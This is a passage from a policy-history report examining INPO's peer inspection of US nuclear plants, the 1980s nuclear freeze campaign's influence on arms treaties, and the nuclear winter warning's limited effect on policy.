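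| Precursors, events that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage | Level in 2000 | About 60% fewer by 2024 | King |
| Inspection findings above the lowest level of concern, per year | Average for 2000–14 | About 70% fewer since 2015 | King |

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns were rare before then too, so this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. The number of precursors, events that could have led to a meltdown, is a better guide, and some still occur every year.

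Wallace's figures start in the 1980s, when INPO already existed, so they don't compare the industry before and after its founding. US government statistics, which go back further, put the average capacity factor at about 65% in 1978, 57% in 1987, 77% in 1995 and 88% in 2000. Reliability got worse during INPO's first eight years and improved sharply afterwards. The early decline is compatible with INPO having helped, since many plants were closed for long periods in the early 1980s to make modifications the NRC had ordered, and INPO needed years to win its authority. But other causes could also explain much of the later improvement.

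Government regulation is the hardest of these to separate from INPO's work. Every American plant came under the stricter NRC and the new institute at almost the same time, so no group of plants had one without the other. More inspection is unlikely to explain the improvement after 2000. *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* points out that performance improved even though the NRC spent about as many hours inspecting each site in 2026 as in 2000. But the inspections themselves changed in 2000, when the NRC replaced a grading system that critics considered subjective with one that concentrated on the greatest risks.

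Better equipment mattered. King attributes much of the fall in serious findings to modifications that made any single equipment failure less dangerous. Weaver also credits the portable pumps and generators that plants bought after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. King's staff got essentially the same results when they counted events per operating reactor, so the closure of old reactors had little effect on the figures since 2000.

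From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that earned money only when they had power to sell. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidated ownership were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not deteriorated at the plants that changed hands and may have improved. Competition probably explains some of the rise in output around 2000, but most of the sales came too late to explain the gains of the early 1990s.

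*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 attempt to isolate INPO's effect. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled its influence on the nuclear fleet and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That result depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO. Still, INPO's influence is plausible where it did work that nobody else was doing, such as comparing how companies managed their plants and passing on the lessons of small failures. A system for sharing such lessons might have alerted operators at Three Mile Island in 1978 to what had happened at Davis-Besse.

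Plant operators also had a financial reason to care about safety. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. Even a chief executive who cared only about money would have had reasons to listen to INPO's advice on avoiding shutdowns. This makes self-regulation easier in the nuclear industry than in one where safety mostly costs money.

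### Secrecy, capture and Davis-Besse

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out what grade INPO has given it. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. INPO's defenders argue that workers will admit mistakes to fellow professionals only if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and Pate's correspondence is franker than most official documents. But if Peach Bottom's grade of 5 in January 1986 had been public, Philadelphia Electric might have been forced to act a year before the shutdown.

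The other standing complaint is capture, meaning that an inspectorate comes to serve the people it inspects. Utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. Rees answers that those executives have a strong interest in catching one another's failures, since an accident at any plant would hurt them all. That shared interest works for dangers that could cause a public disaster, but it offers less protection where strict standards would cost every member money and a lapse would probably never become known.

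Critics have said similar things about the NRC, the regulator on which INPO depends. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, accused the agency of being lax. According to the group, failed diesel generators brought the Vogtle plant in Georgia within hours of a meltdown in 1990, and the NRC closed the matter three years later without new requirements. If both INPO and the NRC depend on the industry's goodwill, each may assume the other is being strict.

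In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had recognised it. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. The agency's inspector general later found that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced that decision.

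The case counts against the system because INPO had set out to detect exactly this kind of management, which put production first and accepted slow deterioration. Defenders can fairly reply that the lining held, that other plants quickly checked their own reactors, and that a single failure in more than twenty years is not a bad record. Peer inspection seems to have been better at raising the general standard than at catching a company that had come to tolerate a serious fault.

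### Chernobyl, the oil industry and the missing new plants

The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 extended the hostage argument across borders, because an accident in Soviet Ukraine had damaged nuclear power's reputation everywhere. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to spread peer review and share experience internationally. INPO helps run WANO's Atlanta centre, which covers North America and plants in Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. Politics has sometimes interfered. Several utilities moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris one because of Russia's war in Ukraine, according to Gallier's interview. WANO also lacks the backing of a single regulator. The Tokyo Electric Power Company was a member when its Fukushima plant melted down in 2011.

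After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US presidential commission wanted oil and gas companies to create a self-policing body modelled on INPO. Morse, in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for British railway managers, stresses that the commission meant this body to supplement government regulation. Oil companies would probably find INPO's methods harder to adopt than utilities did, because they compete for the same fields and contracts. In 1979 American utilities mostly had local monopolies and could recover their costs from customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

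INPO did more to protect the existing plants than the industry's growth prospects. Wallace counts 100 cancelled plants after Three Mile Island and 32 years without a new licence. The accident was only part of the reason, since orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as construction costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The end of expansion also limited the public's exposure to accidents, but this was not the achievement of any safety body.

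### The overhaul of 2025–26

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) lists fixed licensing deadlines among the changes, including 18 months for an application to build and operate a reactor. A year later the agency had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026).

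The changes to inspection matter most for INPO. In March 2026 the commissioners approved a package that, together with earlier changes, cuts direct inspection of existing plants by 38%. King's staff argued that the industry's improved record justified it. The NRC will also stop running the mock attacks that test plants' guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plant owners will lead these drills while the agency observes.

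The commissioners rejected one of the staff's proposed cuts, which would have dropped the team inspection that checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own faults. Marzano (2026), one of the five commissioners, warned in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that this would make an early decline in safety culture harder to notice, and the final decision keeps a smaller inspection every three years. Marzano also observed that the cuts leave the NRC relying more on plant owners, and therefore asked for a review of the agency's agreement with INPO. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memorandum that records the decision, schedules that review to follow an assessment due in December 2028.

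Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended some of the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but INPO achieved its results alongside a regulator that was willing to close a plant. Its record doesn't show how well peer pressure would work with a less active regulator, and Peach Bottom suggests it would work more slowly.

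INPO is doing well, with about 300 employees and 60 more on loan from the industry, and Place says the 2025 orders did not change its direction. But it has had difficulty getting new reactor companies to join. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its rules for very small reactors. Many of these firms have never run a reactor, and some regard INPO as more bureaucracy. An accident at one of them would still hurt the established utilities, which cannot make them join. Insurers may be better able to persuade them, because insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

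## Mass protest as pressure to negotiate: the nuclear freeze campaign

From 1980, the nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Unlike the utilities that founded INPO, it needed the consent of two governments hostile to each other, and it tried to put pressure on the US government by organising American voters. The two countries never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 and 1991 they signed treaties to get rid of thousands of weapons. Historians still disagree about how much the protests contributed to those treaties.

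### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg was an American defence researcher who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm. In December 1979 she spoke to a coalition of peace groups, several of which wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she advised them to ask both superpowers to stop, and said most Americans would then agree.

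In April 1980 Forsberg and three of the groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft built to carry them. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* explains that the two countries would also have stopped making plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs. They could have repaired existing weapons, or replaced them with identical ones, until they negotiated reductions. She thought the moment was right because the two sides were roughly equal. Both were about to build missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles in their silos, which would tempt each side to fire first in a crisis.

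Earlier arms agreements had set ceilings and sub-ceilings that few voters could follow, but people at a town meeting could understand a freeze and vote on it the same evening. The campaign also called for a "mutual" freeze, which answered the charge that peace groups wanted America to disarm alone. Even some arms-control experts who thought a freeze impractical endorsed it as a way to push President Reagan into negotiating. But nobody had written an authoritative, detailed version, so opponents could criticize whatever the slogan left out.

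Critics first questioned whether a freeze could be verified. Satellites could watch missile tests and large plutonium plants, and inspectors could check power reactors with the methods the IAEA already used. Workshops that assembled warheads were much harder to find, and many aircraft could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. Forsberg's supporters replied that a total ban would make checking easier, since any sign of production would be a violation. The consultants of 1946 had said the same about unauthorised uranium mines. They added that a few hidden warheads would hardly matter when each side had 20,000 to 30,000. The critics, including some who had defended earlier treaties as verifiable, probably had the better case when they doubted that either government would accept inspections intrusive enough to check warhead production.

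Critics also attacked the claim that the two sides were equal. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, while the United States had more warheads overall, many of them on submarines and bombers, so it was defensible to call the two roughly equal. But they were not equal in Europe, where about 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles could hit America's allies and the American missiles meant to counter them were not due until late 1983. A freeze would have cancelled the American missiles and left the Soviet ones in place until the two sides negotiated their removal.

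### From Massachusetts to the Senate

Activists in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980, before the campaign's leaders felt ready. A national conference followed in March 1981, and the organisers then chose St Louis for their headquarters to show that the freeze was not just an East Coast cause. Many supporters joined because of Reagan's military build-up and his officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war. The figures below come from Wittner and the National Academies.

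| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballots in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 towns in favour |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour |
| April 1982 | National poll on a verifiable freeze by both sides | 74% for, 18% against |
| 12 June 1982 | Rally in New York | Nearly a million people, the largest American political rally until then |
| 5 August 1982 | House vote on a freeze followed by reductions | Lost, 204 to 202 |
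| September–November 1982 | Ballots in ten states, Washington DC and 37 cities and counties | Won in nine states and all but three localities |
| 4 May 1983 | House vote on a heavily amended freeze | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate vote to set a freeze amendment aside | Set aside, 58 to 40 |

The 1982 ballots on the freeze covered about a third of the American electorate. Counts of the results differ, and the National Academies list 25 wins out of 28. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a freeze, almost the same as the year before.

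This support was broad but not very deep. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites a March 1982 *Newsweek* poll in which 60% favoured a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign. In California the measure passed by only 52% to 48%, after supporters spent about $2 million on advertising.

The House resolution of 1983 was weaker than its margin suggests. It was nonbinding and left American and Soviet negotiators to decide "when and how" to freeze. Opponents had added a clause that would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. A week later, Maar notes, Congress approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped.

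### How the Reagan administration responded

Reagan's officials took the campaign seriously as a political threat. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, chaired an interdepartmental group to counter it, with members from the CIA, the Defense and State Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Information Agency. In an interview Wittner used in a Boston Review essay, McFarlane recalled telling them to get out from behind their desks. Each member and deputy had to make at least four appearances within thirty days, and in every city speak to a college, a civic group and radio or talk-show audiences. The effort ran from spring 1982 to about late spring 1983.

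Memos in the Reagan Library show part of the White House's strategy against the freeze campaign. One aide advised the White House to borrow the word "freeze", warning that it would not otherwise win over any significant part of the movement. Another memo suggested using abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who were then drafting a letter against the arms race. In November 1982, Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it, according to a report that the government declassified the following March.

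The administration also made its own offers. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its intermediate-range ones. In May 1982 he announced talks on cutting long-range weapons, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a partly space-based shield against missiles, which let him promise protection from nuclear war without a freeze.

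Reagan's language also changed. On 17 April 1982, a month after supporters introduced the freeze resolution in Congress, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. One conservative activist complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

### Wittner's case that protest moved policy

Wittner argues that public pressure reached the negotiating table by several routes:

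1. Protests in Western Europe in 1981 led Reagan to propose the zero option. Reagan himself traced it to "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe".
2. Congress, aware of public opinion, paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted. McFarlane recalled that to get money for weapons, the White House needed a credible arms-control policy.
3. Allied governments grew nervous about the protests. In December 1982 Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan that they could not withstand the pressure unless Washington made reasonable offers. By March 1983 the United States was proposing equal numbers of missiles as an interim step.
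4. Reagan's campaign strategists saw fear of nuclear war as a serious weakness in the 1984 election. That January he gave a conciliatory speech calling for an end to all nuclear arms.
5. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from March 1985, met Western activists and took up some of their ideas. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without first settling the dispute over Reagan's shield.
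6. Reagan could hardly reject an offer so close to his own. Shultz thought a reversal would be "political dynamite", and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987.

In Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, former officials say that some of the zero option's designers expected Moscow to refuse it, which would clear the way for deployment. Washington had also hoped to gain propaganda from the Baruch Plan in 1946, but Stalin refused that offer, so the United States had no commitment to honour. Gorbachev accepted the zero option, and Reagan had defended it in public for years, so Reagan was obliged to honour an offer that its designers had meant partly for show.

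Much of Wittner's evidence comes from memoirs and interviews from long after the events, and he sympathised with the movement. But former Reagan officials had little reason to credit their opponents, and memos from 1982 confirm that the White House was worried. His case is weaker for the American campaign. Reagan proposed the zero option while the freeze was still mostly a local cause in the United States, and he was responding more to the protests in Bonn and Amsterdam than to the freeze campaign.

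### The rival explanations

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's own views | In 1945 he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons. Shultz's memoirs describe him pressing for abolition in 1986 against his officials' wishes. | He already held these views in 1981, when his administration had little interest in talks. |
| Gorbachev | Notes of Politburo meetings in February 1987 record his decision to separate the missile talks from the dispute over the shield. | In the same notes he calls the decision a response to world public opinion. |
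| Allied pressure | Shultz's memoirs and interviews with other officials describe frightened European governments asking for real negotiations. | Protest had frightened them, and the British and West German governments disliked the treaty that resulted. |
| Military build-up | Some historians cite remarks by the Soviet diplomat Aleksandr Bessmertnykh at a conference in 1993. | Gorbachev and two senior Soviet officials denied that American strength had overawed them. |

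In *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, the historian Jon Peterson (2011) used many of the same White House papers as Maar but reached a more sceptical conclusion. He thinks Reagan treated the freeze as a re-election problem and never seriously considered it as policy, while the arms build-up went on. That fits the memos, which are mostly about audiences and votes. Peterson also says the movement failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term, but his evidence is mainly from 1982 and cannot settle what happened in 1987.

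The build-up explanation is stronger for the INF Treaty than Wittner allows. In 1981 the United States was offering to give up missiles it had not yet deployed, and by 1987 it had missiles in Europe to trade. If the freeze campaign had won in 1982, the United States would never have deployed them, and Moscow would have had less reason to give up its own. For long-range weapons, the evidence goes against the build-up explanation. Shultz and Frank Carlucci, another senior Reagan official, told the 1993 conference that trouble deploying the MX had pushed Washington to bargain.

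Protest probably did most to bring the United States into negotiations and keep it there, but it explains much less about when agreement came. The largest demonstrations, in 1981–83, produced no treaty. The breakthrough followed a change of leader in Moscow, when the American movement was already shrinking.

### The decline after 1983

Media coverage fell quickly after 1983, even though polls that year had found no drop in support. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made it harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow. Reagan's proposed missile shield offered worried voters an alternative to a freeze. A scientific warning that autumn about the climatic effects of nuclear war did not restore the campaign's momentum.

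The campaign also lost supporters in Congress when it asked more of them. In December 1983 its national conference decided to press Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and new missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. Until then, a member of Congress could vote for the freeze one week and the MX missile the next. In Downs's terms, Congress had now reached the stage of realising the cost.

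The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, never made arms control a defining issue and lost heavily. Peterson also blames the campaign's loose structure. Its St Louis office was a clearinghouse for local groups, and the campaign had no single leader to answer the president's attacks. The same structure had helped it spread quickly in 1981 and 1982.

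In 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). The combined organisation later took the name Peace Action. Wittner, writing about thirty years after Forsberg's speech, called it the largest grassroots peace organisation in the United States. Peace Action passes the ten-year test for durability, but it can only persuade. The campaign left no agency, inspectorate or binding rule of its own.

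### The limits on weapons and tests

The campaign's clearest material result was that it helped limit the number of MX missiles to 50. Many members of Congress also had other reasons to support the cap, because they disliked the missile's cost and doubted that the air force could protect it from attack.

The campaign's link to the end of American nuclear testing is less direct. Gorbachev halted Soviet tests on his own initiative from August 1985 to early 1987, and again in October 1991. Congress then passed a nine-month moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992. Senator Mark Hatfield, one of its sponsors, had also sponsored the freeze resolution ten years earlier. Activists had continued to demand an end to testing, but by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and the military argument for new warheads was much weaker. Wittner overstates the case when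 he says that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s.

A worldwide test ban followed in 1996 but has never entered into force. The Moscow Times (2026) notes that the United States signed but has not ratified it, and that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. President Trump has since threatened to resume American tests.

### The treaties and their end

The INF Treaty and START I went beyond a freeze by requiring both sides to remove existing weapons. But they allowed each side to modernise many of the weapons it kept, which Forsberg had wanted to prevent.

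| Treaty | Main effect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| INF, 1987 | Abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
| START I, 1991 | Cut long-range weapons on both sides | Expired in December 2009 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, 2002 | Further cuts in deployed warheads | Ended in 2011, when New START replaced it |
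| New START, 2010 | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired on 5 February 2026 |

RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) describes New START as the last arms-control mechanism between the United States and Russia. Since it expired, no treaty has limited the size of either country's nuclear arsenal. Narrower agreements, such as the 1988 one on notifying each other of missile launches, never restricted the number of weapons. Both countries still belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it doesn't cap their arsenals.

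On the day New START ended, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). A week later, the Russian foreign minister promised to respect the old limits as long as Washington did. RFE/RL reported that a senior State Department official said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) quoted a Kremlin spokesman complaining about the delay.

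Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date and no plan for arms-control talks. Their declaration repeated the sentence Reagan used in April 1982, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

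## A scientific warning that changed little policy: nuclear winter

In the autumn of 1983, as the nuclear freeze campaign was losing momentum, five American scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause freezing weather and famine, even in countries that no bomb had hit. They called this nuclear winter. The warning led to congressional hearings and several official reviews, but governments founded no permanent body to follow it up.

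The idea arose partly by accident. *Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) describes how the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about nuclear war for a 1982 special issue. Crutzen and his colleague John Birks set out to calculate the damage to the ozone layer. They found little damage, because warheads had become smaller, but while working on the problem they thought of the smoke from fires. They showed that it could absorb much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere, but did not determine how cold the ground would get.

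### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nobody can test the theory by experiment, so researchers break it into steps and model each one:

1. Fire. The heat flash from a nuclear explosion sets buildings alight. The blast that follows can put fires out or start new ones, and nobody knows how well the rubble of a modern city would burn.
2. Soot. Burning wood, plastic and oil give off different mixtures of black soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly, and paler particles. Measurements from city fires are scarce.
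3. Height. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. Smoke is most likely to get there if separate fires merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire that sucks in air from all sides. Sunlight then warms the soot and lifts it further.
4. Lost sunlight. Soot blocks incoming light but lets much of the ground's heat escape to space, so the surface cools. Scientists understand this step fairly well.
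5. Cooling. Land cools within weeks and oceans much more slowly. Rainfall also declines.
6. Crop failure. A fall of one degree Celsius would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. How many people would starve also depends on whether countries kept trading and whether people ate the grain they now feed to animals.

Errors in the early steps carry through to the end. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies the fires, their smoke and human behaviour afterwards as the least certain parts.

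The prediction depended heavily on how much smoke the fires would produce. The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the five scientists, published the assumptions for their main scenario. In it, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burn, with 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and 1.1% of the fuel becomes smoke, producing about 13 million tonnes. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn, with 1.5 grams per square centimetre and 3.6% becoming smoke, which adds about 124 million tonnes. Sagan thought severe effects would begin at roughly 100 million tonnes. If the suburbs had produced half as much smoke, the cities' total would have been about 75 million tonnes, well below that level.

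### The 1983 study

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published the first estimate of the cooling in *Nuclear winter* (1983), a paper in the journal *Science* that is usually called TTAPS, after their initials. Some of them had worked on a dust storm that chilled the surface of Mars in 1971, and they adapted models they had built to study volcanic eruptions. They ran several dozen imaginary wars. Sagan's summary of five of them includes these four, with explosive power in megatons, each equal to a million tons of TNT:

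| War | Explosions | Share of explosive power used on cities and industry | Calculated effect in the northern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 megatons, the main scenario | 10,400 | 20% | Sunlight at a few percent of normal; land at about −20 to −25 °C |
| 3,000 megatons on military targets only | 2,250 | None | Dust alone cools the land by something like 10 °C for a time |
| 100 megatons on cities only | 1,000 | 100% | Nearly as cold and dark as the main scenario |
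| 10,000 megatons, with pessimistic assumptions | 16,160 | 15% | Sunlight at about 0.1% of normal; a year or more until full daylight returns |

The model was one-dimensional, following smoke up and down a single column of air, so it left out the winds that would spread the smoke sideways and bring in mild air from the sea. Sagan acknowledged that these winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40 degrees to 30. He also pointed out that smoke might last longer than in the model, because the upper part of the lower atmosphere is too dry to wash it out quickly.

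The result for the 100-megaton war was the most startling, because that war used less than 1% of the world's arsenals, but the scenario was also the most contrived. It required all 1,000 bombs to set cities on fire, and it assumed that inner-city fires turned 3.3% of their fuel into smoke, three times the share in the main scenario. Martin argues that any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

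### *Parade* before *Science*

Most Americans who heard of nuclear winter did so before other scientists could read the paper. Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983) presented the results on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of about 30 million. Sagan told readers there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". A large press conference and scientific meeting opened in Washington the next day. One of the people promoting the story, quoted in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped. The military had restricted coverage of the invasion, so reporters came home looking for something else to write about. *Science* published the paper on 23 December.

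Nearly 100 scientists had already discussed the work at a meeting in Massachusetts in April, but outsiders could not check the method until almost two months after the headlines.

Sagan (1983) made his policy proposals in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs* that he had finished while the *Science* paper was still in press. He put the threshold for a climatic disaster very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had around 18,000 long-range warheads, so he called for cuts of more than 90% rather than a freeze, which would only stop the numbers from growing. He also argued that a large first strike had become suicidal, because the cold would reach the attacker's country within days even if the victim never fired back.

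Critics objected that the scientists had chosen assumptions to suit these conclusions. Martin does not try to settle who was right about the climate, but finds several choices that favoured the worst case. A sharp threshold helped the case for arms control, and later researchers doubted that one existed. A companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others raised the possibility of human extinction without explaining how everyone would die. Martin's counterexample is Tasmania, an island far to the south with hydroelectric power and many sheep.

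The organisers of the Washington meeting had ruled out discussion of policy to keep it separate from the science. When the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a first strike would amount to suicide, Sagan replied that this was a policy matter. When pressed, he said that if "Nation A" attacked "Nation B" in this way, Nation A would have killed itself.

The argument later became personal. Russell Seitz, an associate of a Harvard research centre, claimed in *The National Interest* that peace campaigners had passed off conjecture as fact, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of his article. Turco answered by calling him a stock investment consultant who dabbled in atmospheric physics, a description that Martin found inaccurate.

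Much of the quarrel was about what the scientists needed to prove. Sagan's side thought it enough to show that a catastrophe was possible, while the critics wanted to know the most likely outcome. For a danger this large, a modest probability is a good reason to act. But Sagan blurred the distinction between possible and likely when he told *Parade*'s readers that scientists seemed to agree on months of freezing darkness, which made his case easy to attack.

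### Later models and official reviews

Over the next few years, scientists in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia repeated the calculations, many using models that included winds, oceans and rain. Most found less cooling than TTAPS had. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two American climate modellers, suggested "nuclear autumn" as a better name, but denied rejecting the basic warning. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that improved models of the early 1990s still put average cooling over land at 10 to 20 degrees. Cooling on that scale would ruin harvests, so the milder name was easy to misunderstand.

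Official reviewers mostly reached the same position. Turco (1986) surveyed several of their reports in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. The US National Research Council called severe climatic effects a clear possibility and thought the real outcome was about as likely to be worse than its main estimate as better. The Royal Society of Canada called the threat formidable. An international project involving hundreds of scientists concluded that a nuclear war might kill more people in countries that took no part in it, mainly through hunger, than in those that fought.

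Congress held hearings on nuclear winter in 1984 and 1985 and ordered the Defense Department to review the subject. In its March 1985 report, the department accepted that climatic effects were possible and said they "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, which in its view meant maintaining deterrence. It also rejected the idea that fear of climatic effects could replace weapons in deterring Moscow. Congress asked for another report in 1986, and the United Nations published its own study in 1988.

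### Why no institution followed

Uncertainty about the size of the effect made it hard to turn the warning into a rule. Sagan's threshold could have given negotiators a number to aim for, but it covered a fourfold range and depended on which targets burned. Once researchers doubted that a sharp threshold existed, negotiators had no clear basis for setting a limit on warheads.

No government agency had a reason to pursue the finding. The Defense Nuclear Agency and the Department of Energy paid for much of the American research, but both were responsible for nuclear weapons and had little to gain from evidence that most of the arsenal was too dangerous to use. The scientists also had no authority over the danger they described. In 1974, molecular biologists could postpone their own experiments, and the NIH was ready to write rules. Atmospheric scientists could only ask two governments to give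 up nine-tenths of their warheads. In Kingdon's terms, they had publicised the problem well but had no proposal that officials could accept.

Those officials could cite deterrence as a reason to change nothing. Everybody already agreed that nuclear war would be terrible, and the prospect of an even worse one could be used to support almost any policy. Sagan cited nuclear winter to argue for disarmament, and Reagan cited it to argue for his missile shield. Soviet officials used it against American plans for limited nuclear war, although an American specialist told Congress in 1984 that he saw no sign of it in Soviet military doctrine.

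The warning also came late in the public alarm over nuclear war. Surveys suggest that Americans' fear had peaked before October 1983 and that support for a freeze was no longer growing. Martin adds that much of the public had long assumed a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone, so the findings confirmed what many already believed.

The end of the Cold War then removed most of the remaining interest in nuclear winter, but it cannot explain the whole decline. Scouras and colleagues found that publications on the subject peaked soon after 1983 and had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

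The strongest evidence that the warning influenced policy comes from Moscow. Martin reports that Soviet scientists close to Gorbachev seem to have used it to shape disarmament proposals, and Gorbachev said in 2000 that it had been a great stimulus to act. But Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that it contributed much to the arms cuts of the late 1980s. Gorbachev had other reasons to want those cuts, including the cost of the arms race, so his recollection is weak evidence of the warning's influence.

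### The return of the subject

Research revived in 2007, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that attacks totalling little more than one megaton could cool the world by an average of 1.25 degrees for years and reduce rainfall by 10%. The same group also modelled a large American–Russian war again and calculated that the global average temperature would fall by seven to eight degrees. That figure is smaller than the 1983 result, but it includes the oceans, and the cold lasted for years instead of months.

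In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the India–Pakistan war and found no nuclear winter. The team used the same climate model as an earlier group that had found serious cooling, so the disagreement was almost entirely about the fires. The fire in the Los Alamos simulation sent much less soot into the upper atmosphere. Robock and Toon replied that this fire did not resemble a mass fire in a crowded South Asian city. In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but a faster recovery than the earlier group had found.

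Congress ordered a new review in its defence legislation for 2021, and the National Academies published it on 25 June 2025 (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much any particular war would cool the world, so American officials still lack an agreed estimate more than forty years after TTAPS. It found that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist. It proposed four wars for future study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and asked federal agencies to organise comparisons in which different groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists routinely do.

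Toon was still making the case in a lecture at Stanford in October 2026. CISAC's announcement, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many.

### The United Nations panel

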